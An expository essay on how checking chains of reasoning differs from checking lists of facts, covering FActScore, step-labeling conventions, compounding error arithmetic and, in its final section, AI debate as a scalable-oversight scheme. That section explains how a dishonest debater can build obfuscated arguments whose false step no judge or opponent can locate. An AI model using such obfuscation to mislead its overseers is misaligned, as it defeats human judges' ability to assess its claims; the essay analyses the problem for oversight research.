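# Verifying chains of reasoning compared with verifying independent factual claims

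## Lists of facts and chains of reasoning

Verifying a text means judging whether its statements are correct. Editors do this for magazine articles, referees for mathematical papers, and examiners for students' exam answers. Language models, which are AI programs that write text on request, have made the task larger because they produce biographies, proofs and reports faster than anyone can read them closely. The usual approach is to cut the text into short pieces, judge each piece and combine the judgments.

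How well this works depends on how the pieces relate to one another. A biography is mostly a list of facts, and a wrong date of death doesn't make the place of birth wrong. A proof or a calculation is a reasoning chain, an ordered series of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A verifier, meaning any person, model or program that judges correctness, therefore has a rather different job in each case.

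### Checking a list

A fact-checker might receive this short biography: "Albert Einstein was a physicist. He was born in Germany in 1879 and died in 1965." It contains one mistake, since Einstein died in 1955. The checker first splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be judged true or false. This biography has four: Einstein's profession, country of birth, year of birth and year of death. The checker then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Died in 1965" becomes "Albert Einstein died in 1965", because a judge who saw only the original words would not know whom to look up. Finally, the checker finds evidence for each claim, perhaps in an encyclopedia, and compares the two to reach a verdict. Three claims pass and one fails, so the biography scores 75%.

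Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, turned a routine of this kind into a measure for language models. Let $y$ be a model's response, $A_y$ the list of atomic claims in it, and $C$ a source that the reader trusts. Then

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The term $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the share of claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over only the requests it answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and used Wikipedia as the source. One group of annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a draft split by a model, and another group judged the claims. The score measures support rather than truth because sources conflict and readers differ over which to trust. It also ignores omissions, so a biography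 consisting of one sentence that the source supports scores 100%.

The definition explicitly assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source's own statements neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, which is one reason they were chosen. The formula also assumes that each claim can be judged independently, since each term of the sum involves only one claim and the source. Reordering the four claims about Einstein, or deleting one, does not change the verdicts on the others, so a different person could judge each claim without seeing the rest.

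Even in biographies, claims occasionally depend on other claims. If a model invents a sister for its subject, a sentence about the sister's career depends on that invention. The annotators had a separate label, "irrelevant", which included claims that depended on an earlier unsupported one.

### A chain with two slips

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) includes an algebra problem that has since appeared in other papers. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the solver has to find the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14, and 14/35 does equal 2/5.

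A faulty solution to the same problem appears in You, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, the paper that introduces a checking method called ARES. They adapted it from a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. The faulty part runs:

1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5
2. 5x = 9x − 20
3. x = 5

The solver miscopied 2/5 as 3/5 in step 1 and made an arithmetic error in step 2, where 3(3x − 7) should be 9x − 21, not 9x − 20. The algebra in step 3 is correct, since 5x = 9x − 20 gives 4x = 20 and x = 5, but the answer is wrong because of the earlier errors.

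A premise is an earlier step or given fact that a step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition for premises that are earlier steps. A step's premises must be enough for a checker to verify it, and removing any one of them must make the step impossible to verify. Step 3's premise is step 2, step 2's premise is step 1, and step 1 depends on the wording of the problem.

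Steps 1 and 2 each contain a native error, a mistake made in the step itself. Step 3 contains an inherited error, because it follows correctly from a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, and You and colleagues call it a propagated error. Step 2 also has a wrong premise, but its error counts as native because Mukherjee and colleagues look for inherited errors only among steps that contain no mistake of their own.

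Judging that a step is true is different from judging that it follows from earlier steps, and a step can pass either test without passing the other. Step 3 follows from the steps before it but is false. If the solver had written x = 14 directly under 5x = 9x − 20, that step would have been true but would not have followed. Lee and Hockenmaier use "groundedness" for agreement with the given information and "validity" for following from earlier steps, and they illustrate the difference with Einstein's death. If the given text has 1955 as the year he died, the claim "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded. If earlier steps give only his birth in 1879 and his death at 76, the same claim is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A claim that does not follow may still be true. In an example from You and colleagues, a few sentences about Sarah putting on running shoes at sunset do not imply that she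 lives in Philadelphia, though she may well live there.

A checker often cannot look up whether the steps in a chain of reasoning are true. No reference work lists the value of x in this problem, for example. The checker would have to solve the problem independently before substituting 14 for x and seeing that all three steps are false. Without the answer, the checker can still judge whether each step follows from its premises, but must be able to see those premises.

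In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) count an ordered list of claims as correct if every claim is deducible from the claims before it, the problem and a body of accepted truths. They say that judging claims independently may suit biographies but is insufficient for reasoning, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) takes the same view. Two of the assumptions behind FActScore also fail for reasoning. Steps are not equally important, since an error does more damage when much of the reasoning depends on it, and people can dispute whether a step follows. Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately do not define "deducible" formally, because what is immediate to a professional mathematician may not be immediate to a child.

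Chains of reasoning can also branch. In another of their examples, the solver has to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line and add them. The solver works out the slope and uses it to get p = 8, which is right, and q = −16.5, which should be −21.5, so the sum is wrong. A dependency graph, which shows steps as points and has an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it, would have two branches that leave the slope and meet at the sum. The error in q affects the sum but not p.

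Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use this solution to show the problem with treating steps as a list. A filter that removed doubtful claims one by one deleted a line giving a second expression for the slope but kept the next line, which set the two expressions equal. Tracking the dependencies between steps avoids this, but it requires a dependency graph, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* cautions that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

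### What to call the steps after the first error

Anyone who marks a chain of reasoning step by step has to decide how to treat the steps after a mistake. Researchers disagree about this, and the choice changes what a verifier's score means.

Many studies leave the steps after the first error unjudged. Lightman and colleagues hired people to label the steps of model-written solutions and trained their verifier on labels only up to the first incorrect step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, ask a model to name the earliest faulty step, or to answer −1 if there is none, because correctness becomes ambiguous after an error. A solver who gets x = 2 where x should be 3 may then apply every rule of algebra correctly to the wrong number. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the same difficulty and a blunt solution, which is to discard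 everything after the first incorrect step. Under this convention, the only error recorded in the fraction problem is the miscopied 3/5, so a verifier that noticed only the slip in step 2 would earn no credit.

Other papers count later steps as wrong if they depend on an error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks as incorrect any step that contains a mistake or derives from one, following mathematics competitions, where only an entirely correct solution earns full points. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, faults a later step if it introduces a new error, takes an earlier error as a factual premise or actively reinforces a mistaken line of thought. It does not fault a locally valid step merely because an earlier step was wrong.

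*AutoPRM* (2024) uses a stricter rule: every step after the first significant error is incorrect, whether or not it depends on that error. If the solver of the straight-line problem had worked out q before p, the correct p = 8 would count as incorrect under this rule but not under Pandit and colleagues' rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes rather than single steps, where a prefix is the chain up to and including a given step. If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the position of the first error determines all the labels.

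A checker can also mark inherited errors separately, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. They find the premises of each step, test the step for native errors, and then search the dependency graph for sound steps with a faulty premise. School examiners have a similar practice. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* defines "error carried forward" as a rule that keeps a learner from losing marks more than once for the same mistake. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), for a mathematics certificate in England, lets examiners give "follow through" marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. A student who genuinely miscopies a number can usually keep all the method marks and lose only accuracy marks. Someone who copied 3/5 and made no other mistakes would reach x = 5.25 and could lose very few marks.

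Applied to the fraction problem, the conventions give these labels:

| Step | Follows from its premise? | Later steps unjudged | Later steps wrong | Inherited errors separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | No | Wrong | Wrong | Native error |
| 2. 5x = 9x − 20 | No | No label | Wrong | Native error |
| 3. x = 5 | Yes | No label | Wrong | Inherited error |

The best way to label the steps depends on what the labels are for. Someone repairing the solution needs to know the native errors, because correcting step 3 requires no new idea once steps 1 and 2 are right. If the goal is to use the answer, the reader also needs a warning about step 3, because an inherited error there is as harmful as a native one.

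### Knowing that there is an error and knowing where

Substituting x = 5 into the original fraction gives 5/8, not 2/5. This proves that the solution contains an error but doesn't show which step is wrong. In a list of facts, detecting an error also locates it, since a checker who finds that the encyclopedia contradicts the year 1965 has already found the bad claim. A checker can detect an error in a chain without locating it. As Lightman and colleagues explain, a wrong final answer shows that at least one mistake exists, whereas labels on the steps also show where it is.

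Pandit and colleagues set three separate tasks: judging the whole response, judging each step, and identifying the first faulty step. Judging the whole response is easier to get right, because a verifier can blame the wrong step and still correctly conclude that the solution is faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers solutions to physics problems, also labels the final answer and the first false step separately. Finding that step takes subject knowledge and a close reading of the whole solution. The paper's rule is to record the earliest false step, even if a later one contributed more to the final answer.

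Checking the final answer is also an unreliable way to detect errors in reasoning. A wrong answer proves that something went wrong, but faulty steps can also produce a right one. The solver who wrote x = 14 under 5x = 9x − 20 would pass any test that checked only the last line, even though x = 14 does not follow from that equation.

This difference affects plans to supervise AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of people, a goal that Zheng and colleagues, among others, call scalable oversight. One such plan, factored evaluation, divides a large piece of work into small parts, gives each part to a judge who does not see the rest, and combines the verdicts. It assumes that judges can assess small parts separately. They can do so for the Einstein biography. In the fraction problem, however, a judge who sees only "x = 5" has no basis for assessing it, and a judge who sees "5x =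 9x − 20, therefore x = 5" will correctly approve the step. The scheme then relies on other judges to reject steps 1 and 2, and on a record of which steps depend on which, so that rejecting those steps also means rejecting the answer.

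## Theory: how errors add up in a list and in a chain

A long chain is harder to check than a list of the same length, even with competent judges and a complete record of dependencies. Much of the difference comes from simple arithmetic.

### Averages and weakest links

A list of claims gets an average score. If 19 of its 20 claims are true it scores 95%, and a list of 2,000 claims with the same error rate also scores 95%. A chain is only as good as its weakest step. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, express this as a product:

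$$\text{Correctness}(S)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}V(s_i)$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is 1 if step $i$ follows from the problem and the earlier steps and 0 otherwise, so one invalid step makes the whole product 0.

Suppose that each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of containing no native error, and that errors are independent, so a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that the whole chain is sound is then $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An author with this error rate would write lists that were 95% true on average, but nearly two thirds of the author's 20-step proofs would be faulty.

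Guo and colleagues had graduate students in mathematics judge model-written solutions to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound throughout in only 39.7%. Solutions in the full dataset averaged about five steps. If every solution had exactly five steps and errors were independent, 83% accuracy per step would produce roughly the 39.7% figure.

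Each scoring rule misleads when applied to the other kind of text. Min and colleagues describe two biographies that score 66.7% and 10%. An all-or-nothing rule would give both zero, although the first is much more useful. Averaging the steps of a proof is too lenient, since a 20-step proof with one fatal gap would score 95%.

Small gains in accuracy are therefore worth far more in a chain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length $H$ at which a model's chance of a flawless run falls to $s$, if each step is right with probability $p$:

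$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A chain of about 14 steps has an even chance of containing no errors if each step is 95% accurate. At 99% accuracy the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises a list's score by less than one percentage point but allows a chain ten times as long for the same chance of success. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself.

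### Spot checks

A checker can estimate the accuracy of a list from a random sample of its claims. If 95 of 100 sampled claims are true, the usual margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The margin is practically the same for a list of 10,000 claims as for a list of a million, and because the sample is random, it doesn't matter whether the errors cluster in one part of the text.

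Random checks are much worse at finding a single bad step in a chain than at estimating the accuracy of a list. If a chain has $n$ steps, one of them bad, and the checker examines $k$ at random, the chance that the bad step is among them is $k/n$. Checking 100 steps is certain to find it in a 100-step proof, but has only a 10% chance in a 1,000-step proof, where a 90% chance would require checking 900 steps. A list of 1,000 claims with one error is 99.9% accurate, so a sample that misses the error still gives a nearly correct estimate of 100%.

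More errors make sampling easier. With five bad steps among 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 41% chance of including at least one, and one is enough to reject the proof. An early slip can make hundreds of later steps false, but these inherited errors help only a checker who can recognise a false step without relying on its premises. A checker who judges only whether each step follows from earlier ones has to sample the slip itself.

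### A verifier's own mistakes

A verifier can reject a correct item or accept a faulty one. Its acceptance rate is the share of correct items it accepts, and its detection rate is the share of faulty items it rejects. An acceptance rate of 98% per step means a false alarm on 2% of correct steps.

On a list, these mistakes shift the score slightly, and anyone who knows the two rates can correct for the shift. Suppose 95% of the claims on a list are true, and the verifier accepts 98% of true claims and detects 90% of false ones. On average, it will pass 93.6% of the claims, and working backwards from that figure with those rates gives the original 95%.

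A verifier that checks a chain step by step rejects the whole chain if it raises a false alarm on any step. With a 2% false alarm rate per step, it accepts a correct 50-step proof with probability $0.98^{50}$, about 36%, and rejects about 64% of correct proofs. If a proof contains one bad step that the verifier can never detect, false alarms on the other 49 steps still make it reject the proof 63% of the time. The verifier would look fairly strict, but its verdicts would contain almost no information about whether a whole proof is correct. To wrongly reject only 10% of correct proofs, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per step for 50-step proofs and about 0.02% for 500-step proofs.

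A verifier can reduce false alarms by checking each flagged step again and rejecting it only if the second check also flags it. If the two checks were independent, the false alarm rate for each step would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and the verifier would reject only 2% of correct 50-step proofs. The detection rate would also fall, from 90% to 81%. In practice, a verifier that misreads a step once may well misread it the same way again, which makes the gain smaller.

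Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, applies similar arithmetic to mathematical proofs. With a 1% chance of misjudging each step, a checker has about a 37% chance of correctly assessing a 100-step proof, less than 14% for 200 steps and less than 2% for 400. A full logical derivation of even a straightforward result in number theory can take thousands of inferences. Yet mathematicians evidently do judge at least some proofs reliably, so Avigad concludes that other mechanisms must explain this reliability.

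### When errors are not independent

The figure of 36% for 20 steps depends heavily on errors being independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, a solver who misunderstands a definition may misuse it five times in the same proof. Such clustering doesn't change the expected score for a list, which is 95% if each claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The share of 20-step chains that are flawless could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the errors are distributed. If a solver got either every step right or every step wrong, 95% of the chains would be flawless. If two errors never occurred in the same chain, every chain would contain exactly one error and none would be flawless.

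The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of error in the individual steps. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates this with two broken matches in a matchbox. The box has length 1, and the matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which represent the probabilities of two statements. Laid lengthwise, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, so the probability that both statements are true is at least 70%. The chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 30%, which is the sum of their individual chances of being false, 10% and 20%. Adding further statements one at a time extends the result to any number.

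The table shows what this means for steps that are each 99% likely to be right.

| Steps | Flawless at worst | Flawless if errors are independent | Flawless at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 20 | 80% | 81.8% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

When the total risk is small, the guaranteed figure is nearly as good as the one that assumes independence, so dropping that assumption makes little difference. For long chains, the guarantee becomes uninformative.

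Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with recognising what this implies for logic. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, $u$. If premises $A_1,\dots,A_n$ together entail a conclusion $C$, then

$$u(C)\le u(A_1)+\dots+u(A_n)$$

In a valid argument, the premises together entail the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true. If two premises are each 99% probable, the chance that at least one is false is at most 2%, so the conclusion is at least 98% probable.

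This works only if the argument is valid. In one of Edgington's examples, Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. It follows that Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If the numbers are instead the chances of winning at tennis, nothing follows about whether Mary will beat Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue without Mary beating Sue.

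To apply the theorem to a chain whose steps may be invalid, one can treat "this step follows from its premises" as an extra premise for each step. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most the sum of each starting fact's chance of being false and each step's chance of being invalid. Inherited errors add nothing to this sum, because it already includes the native errors that cause them. The sum can also omit any steps that a dependency graph shows the conclusion doesn't use.

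Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, prove that the limit can't be improved in general. When every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the full sum, or 1 if the sum is larger. If each premise has uncertainty $\varepsilon$, an argument therefore needs fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ premises, or some redundancy, to guarantee that its conclusion has a probability above zero. At 5% uncertainty, 20 essential premises are enough to remove that guarantee.

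In their survey example, 1,000 people report that they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion "all 1,000 are Democrats" has no guaranteed probability above zero, because the uncertainties add up to 20, which is more than 1. The conclusion "more than 900 are Democrats" has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, even if the errors aren't independent. On average 20 reports are wrong, and the conclusion fails only if at least 100 are, which can happen at most a fifth of the time. If the errors are independent, it almost never happens. A claim about a list's overall accuracy is like the "more than 900" conclusion in that it allows some errors, whereas a proof is correct only if every step holds.

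### Arguments that are weak everywhere

An argument can also fail even though a checker would not call any of its steps false. The lottery paradox is the standard example. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 won't win" is almost certainly true, and so is the same claim about each of the other tickets. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is false. One of the claims must therefore be false, but a checker can't tell which before the draw. Edgington pairs this with the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes each statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

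Everyday arguments can have the same weakness when each link is only probable. A detective might reason that the car outside the bank was probably Smith's, that Smith was probably driving it, that the driver was probably waiting for the robbers, and that the driver probably knew of the robbery in advance. If each link has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is about 41%. Four judges who each checked whether one link was more likely than not would all be correct to approve their links, but together they would approve an argument in which at least one link is probably wrong.

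The loss occurs when judges turn degrees of doubt into a yes or no. Edgington observes of belief in general that combining two nearly certain beliefs is almost harmless, but repeating the operation makes the result less and less certain. Judges could report probabilities instead, and someone could add up their doubts, but a judge may find it hard to tell a 0.1% doubt from a 1% doubt. In a 100-step chain, doubts of 0.1% per step guarantee that the conclusion is at least 90% probable, while doubts of 1% per step guarantee nothing. Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately with an obfuscated argument, in which every step looks plausible although the conclusion is false.

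### Redundancy

All of these calculations assume that one error ruins the conclusion. Many arguments offer more than one route to it. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, compare a single line of $2k$ steps with two independent lines of $k$ steps, either of which is enough. If each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of failure changes from

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{2k}\quad\text{to}\quad\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{k}\bigr)^2$$

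Suppose a conclusion rests on a chain of 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of error. Replacing the chain with two independent 10-step routes to the same conclusion lowers the chance that the conclusion is left without a sound argument from 64% to 16%. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance falls from about 2% to 0.01%. These figures hold only if the routes are independent. If both use the same doubtful lemma, an error in that lemma can still leave the conclusion unsupported.

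Viteri and DeDeo extracted networks of dependencies from 48 proofs written in Coq, a system in which a computer checks each step, and from four texts written by people. They simulated how belief spreads through these networks, both forwards from premises to conclusions and backwards, since a plausible conclusion makes its premises more credible. With a 1% error rate per link, confidence in the theorem ended up higher than confidence in any single link for most of the machine-aided proofs. This effect depends on many paths between claims, so it can't occur in a simple linear chain.

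This helps explain why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but it doesn't show that the proofs are correct. The model describes belief, and Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a logical error could gain the same near-certainty if its consequences seemed reasonable.

### Long model outputs and self-correction

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models face the same exponential decay. If each token, a small unit of text, has an error probability of $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this formula is accurate only when errors are independent, whereas a model reads its earlier output as it generates each new token. The paper adds that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

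Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate by giving models a dictionary of words with numerical values. At each turn the model had to look up a word and add its value to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models with more planted mistakes in their record were less accurate at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model updated a wrong total properly. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

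*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes such snowballing with a rough formula. The failure rate at step $t$ is about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the failure rate of a step after a correct history and $c$ measures the influence of earlier errors. With $\bar q$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.05, the failure rate reaches about 11% by step 50. The formula is an illustration, and the paper does not fit it to data.

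Snowballing lowers the average accuracy of the steps, but it can't reduce the share of flawless chains, because it begins only after a first error. That share depends on how accurate each step is when all earlier steps are correct. Hou and Zhou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that on repetitive tasks the share of flawless outputs fell faster than exponentially and collapsed around a characteristic length. This requires errors to become more likely at later steps even when everything before them is right. Sinha and colleagues found a similar decline in smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history.

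These effects also occur in lists written by models. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate. They suggest this is partly because earlier errors lead to later ones, and partly because the basic facts that come first, such as nationality, appear more often in training data. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of inconsistencies in long stories rose roughly in proportion to length. If the rate of errors per page is constant, an average score stays level as stories get longer, but the chance of a flawless story falls.

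Self-correction makes a sound chain more likely. If a solver makes errors in 5% of steps but catches and repairs four fifths of them before going on, the effective error rate is 1%, and the chance of a sound 20-step chain rises from 36% to 82%. How often models manage this varies. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove the snowballing that Sinha and colleagues observed, but hiding the earlier turns from them reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) similarly found that isolating the steps of a long task did more for reliability than shortening the text the model had to read. Isolation suits a running total, where the next step needs only the latest value, but a step in a proof may need a premise from many pages earlier.

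## Theory: arguments whose faulty step cannot be located

Calculations based on error rates treat errors as accidental, but an author who wants to mislead can choose where to put an error and may be able to hide it where nobody can find it. Researchers studying how to supervise AI systems have examined this problem mostly through debate, a scheme in which one AI model looks for faults in another's argument.

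### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI models and a human judge. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks as the winner whichever model gave the most true and useful information. In their example, two models called Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

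A full case for one destination would be an enormous tree containing every point about every place, with all the objections and replies. A debate follows a single branch, and the judge needs to assess only the claim at its end. If both models choose their moves well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

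Their example of counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims 173. She must then split the claim into counts for the numbers below 512 and for the rest. The true counts are 97 and 75, so Alice must misstate at least one of them to reach 173. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after ten splits one number remains. The judge does some addition during the debate and then checks whether that number is prime. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the debate takes 300 rounds, although the range contains more numbers than the observable universe has atoms.

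A dispute about a long proof could narrow in the same way. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows neither term can still see whether its last statement follows from the three before it. Alice can't reject those three as well, because by naming the first mistake she accepted everything before it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open empirical question whether people are good at judging sentences full of words they don't understand.

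### What debaters with unlimited power can settle

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can, in principle, settle any question in a large class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. For each such problem, some judge with modest computing power always reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Without debate, a judge of the same power could answer only questions that are easy to solve or, with one model's help, questions whose answers are easy to check.

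Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In their main technique, cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate value of a computation, and the other, Bob, gives the position of one wrong value. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the position and three more for Alice's value at that gate and the values of its two inputs.

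Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob needs it to say which half of the prime count is wrong, since knowing that the total is wrong isn't enough. Debate moves the work of locating the error from the judge to Bob, who can recount the primes if his computing power is unlimited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a real model, finding the flawed part may take far more computation than inventing the parts did.

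### Factoring RSA-2048

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this difficulty the obfuscated argument problem, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Neither debater can find the faulty step in such an argument. One of their two examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes that nobody has published.

A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and the remainder is 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime but doesn't identify its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this test, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

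Now suppose that Alice argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors except itself. Alice picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no such factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no such factor above X.

The claims can't both be true, because that would make RSA-2048 prime. Both debaters can run the test and see that it isn't prime, so they can tell that Alice's argument contains an error. But Alice has chosen X so that, as far as either debater can tell, each claim is equally likely to be the false one.

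Identifying the false claim would help to factor RSA-2048. The smaller of the number's two secret primes must be below its square root, so Alice can restrict the argument to that range and split it in two, and exactly one half will contain the prime. Anyone who could always tell which half could keep halving the range and find the prime after about a thousand correct answers. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

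Bob can honestly reply that one of the claims must be wrong and that nobody can say which. But a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a sound argument. Bob's own case that RSA-2048 is composite also rests on two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. Alice can insist that one of these is wrong without saying which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who says it has a flaw somewhere. Any step the judge samples from Bob's argument will be correct, and so will nearly any step from Alice's.

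Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a fault in that proof is stronger evidence that it has none. But when people debated physics, dishonest debaters produced arguments without such an obvious weakness.

### One false statement among 1,024

The other example uses only elementary logic. Write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Alice wants to argue for a statement F that is in fact false. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely and claims A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Alice then supports each of these with two more claims, using further statements B and C that are also 50% likely:

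- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 imply A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 imply A ⇒ F, so the argument is valid. Since F is false, at least one of the four claims must be false, and exactly one is.

If A is true, 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because an "if" statement with a true second part is always true. A ⇒ F is then false, so the error is in the second pair. If C is true, 2.1 is false because its first part is true and its second part is false, while 2.2 is true because its first part is false. If C is false, 2.1 is true and 2.2 is false. If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are both true, and whether B is true determines which of 1.1 and 1.2 is false in the same way.

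| A | Deciding statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one.

Alice can repeat the second kind of split as often as necessary. To support any statement S, she picks a new statement P that is 50% likely and claims P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one claim is false: the first if P is true, and the second if P is false. Each split therefore leaves the number of errors unchanged but makes an existing error harder to find.

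Ten rounds of splitting produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, its leaves. Exactly one leaf is false, and each has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, of being that one. A judge who treated these risks as independent would calculate the chance that every leaf is true as

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024}\approx 37\%$$

The true chance is zero, so the judge would have given exactly the right odds on every claim and still found a false conclusion fairly credible. This is the worst case possible under Adams's theorem, because the uncertainties of the leaves add up to exactly 1.

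A debate about this tree would usually reach the wrong result. Bob has to choose a side at each of the ten splits, with a 50% chance of being right each time, so he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. Otherwise the debate ends at a true claim and Alice wins. Bob could find the error if he knew ten facts, because a single statement, such as A or C, determines the correct side at each split. To prevent this, Alice only has to choose statements that neither debater can settle.

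### Writing the whole argument out

One remedy, used in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, is to require Alice to write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob then names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of questions for human judges stays constant. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

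This rule excludes Alice's argument about RSA-2048, because to write it out in full she would have to show a failed division for every prime up to its square root, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. Bob's argument consists of one run of the test and a proof that the test works, which is short enough to write down. The tree with 1,024 leaves is also short enough, but Alice would have to justify every leaf in steps that a person could judge. Bob could then read all the justifications and find the bad one.

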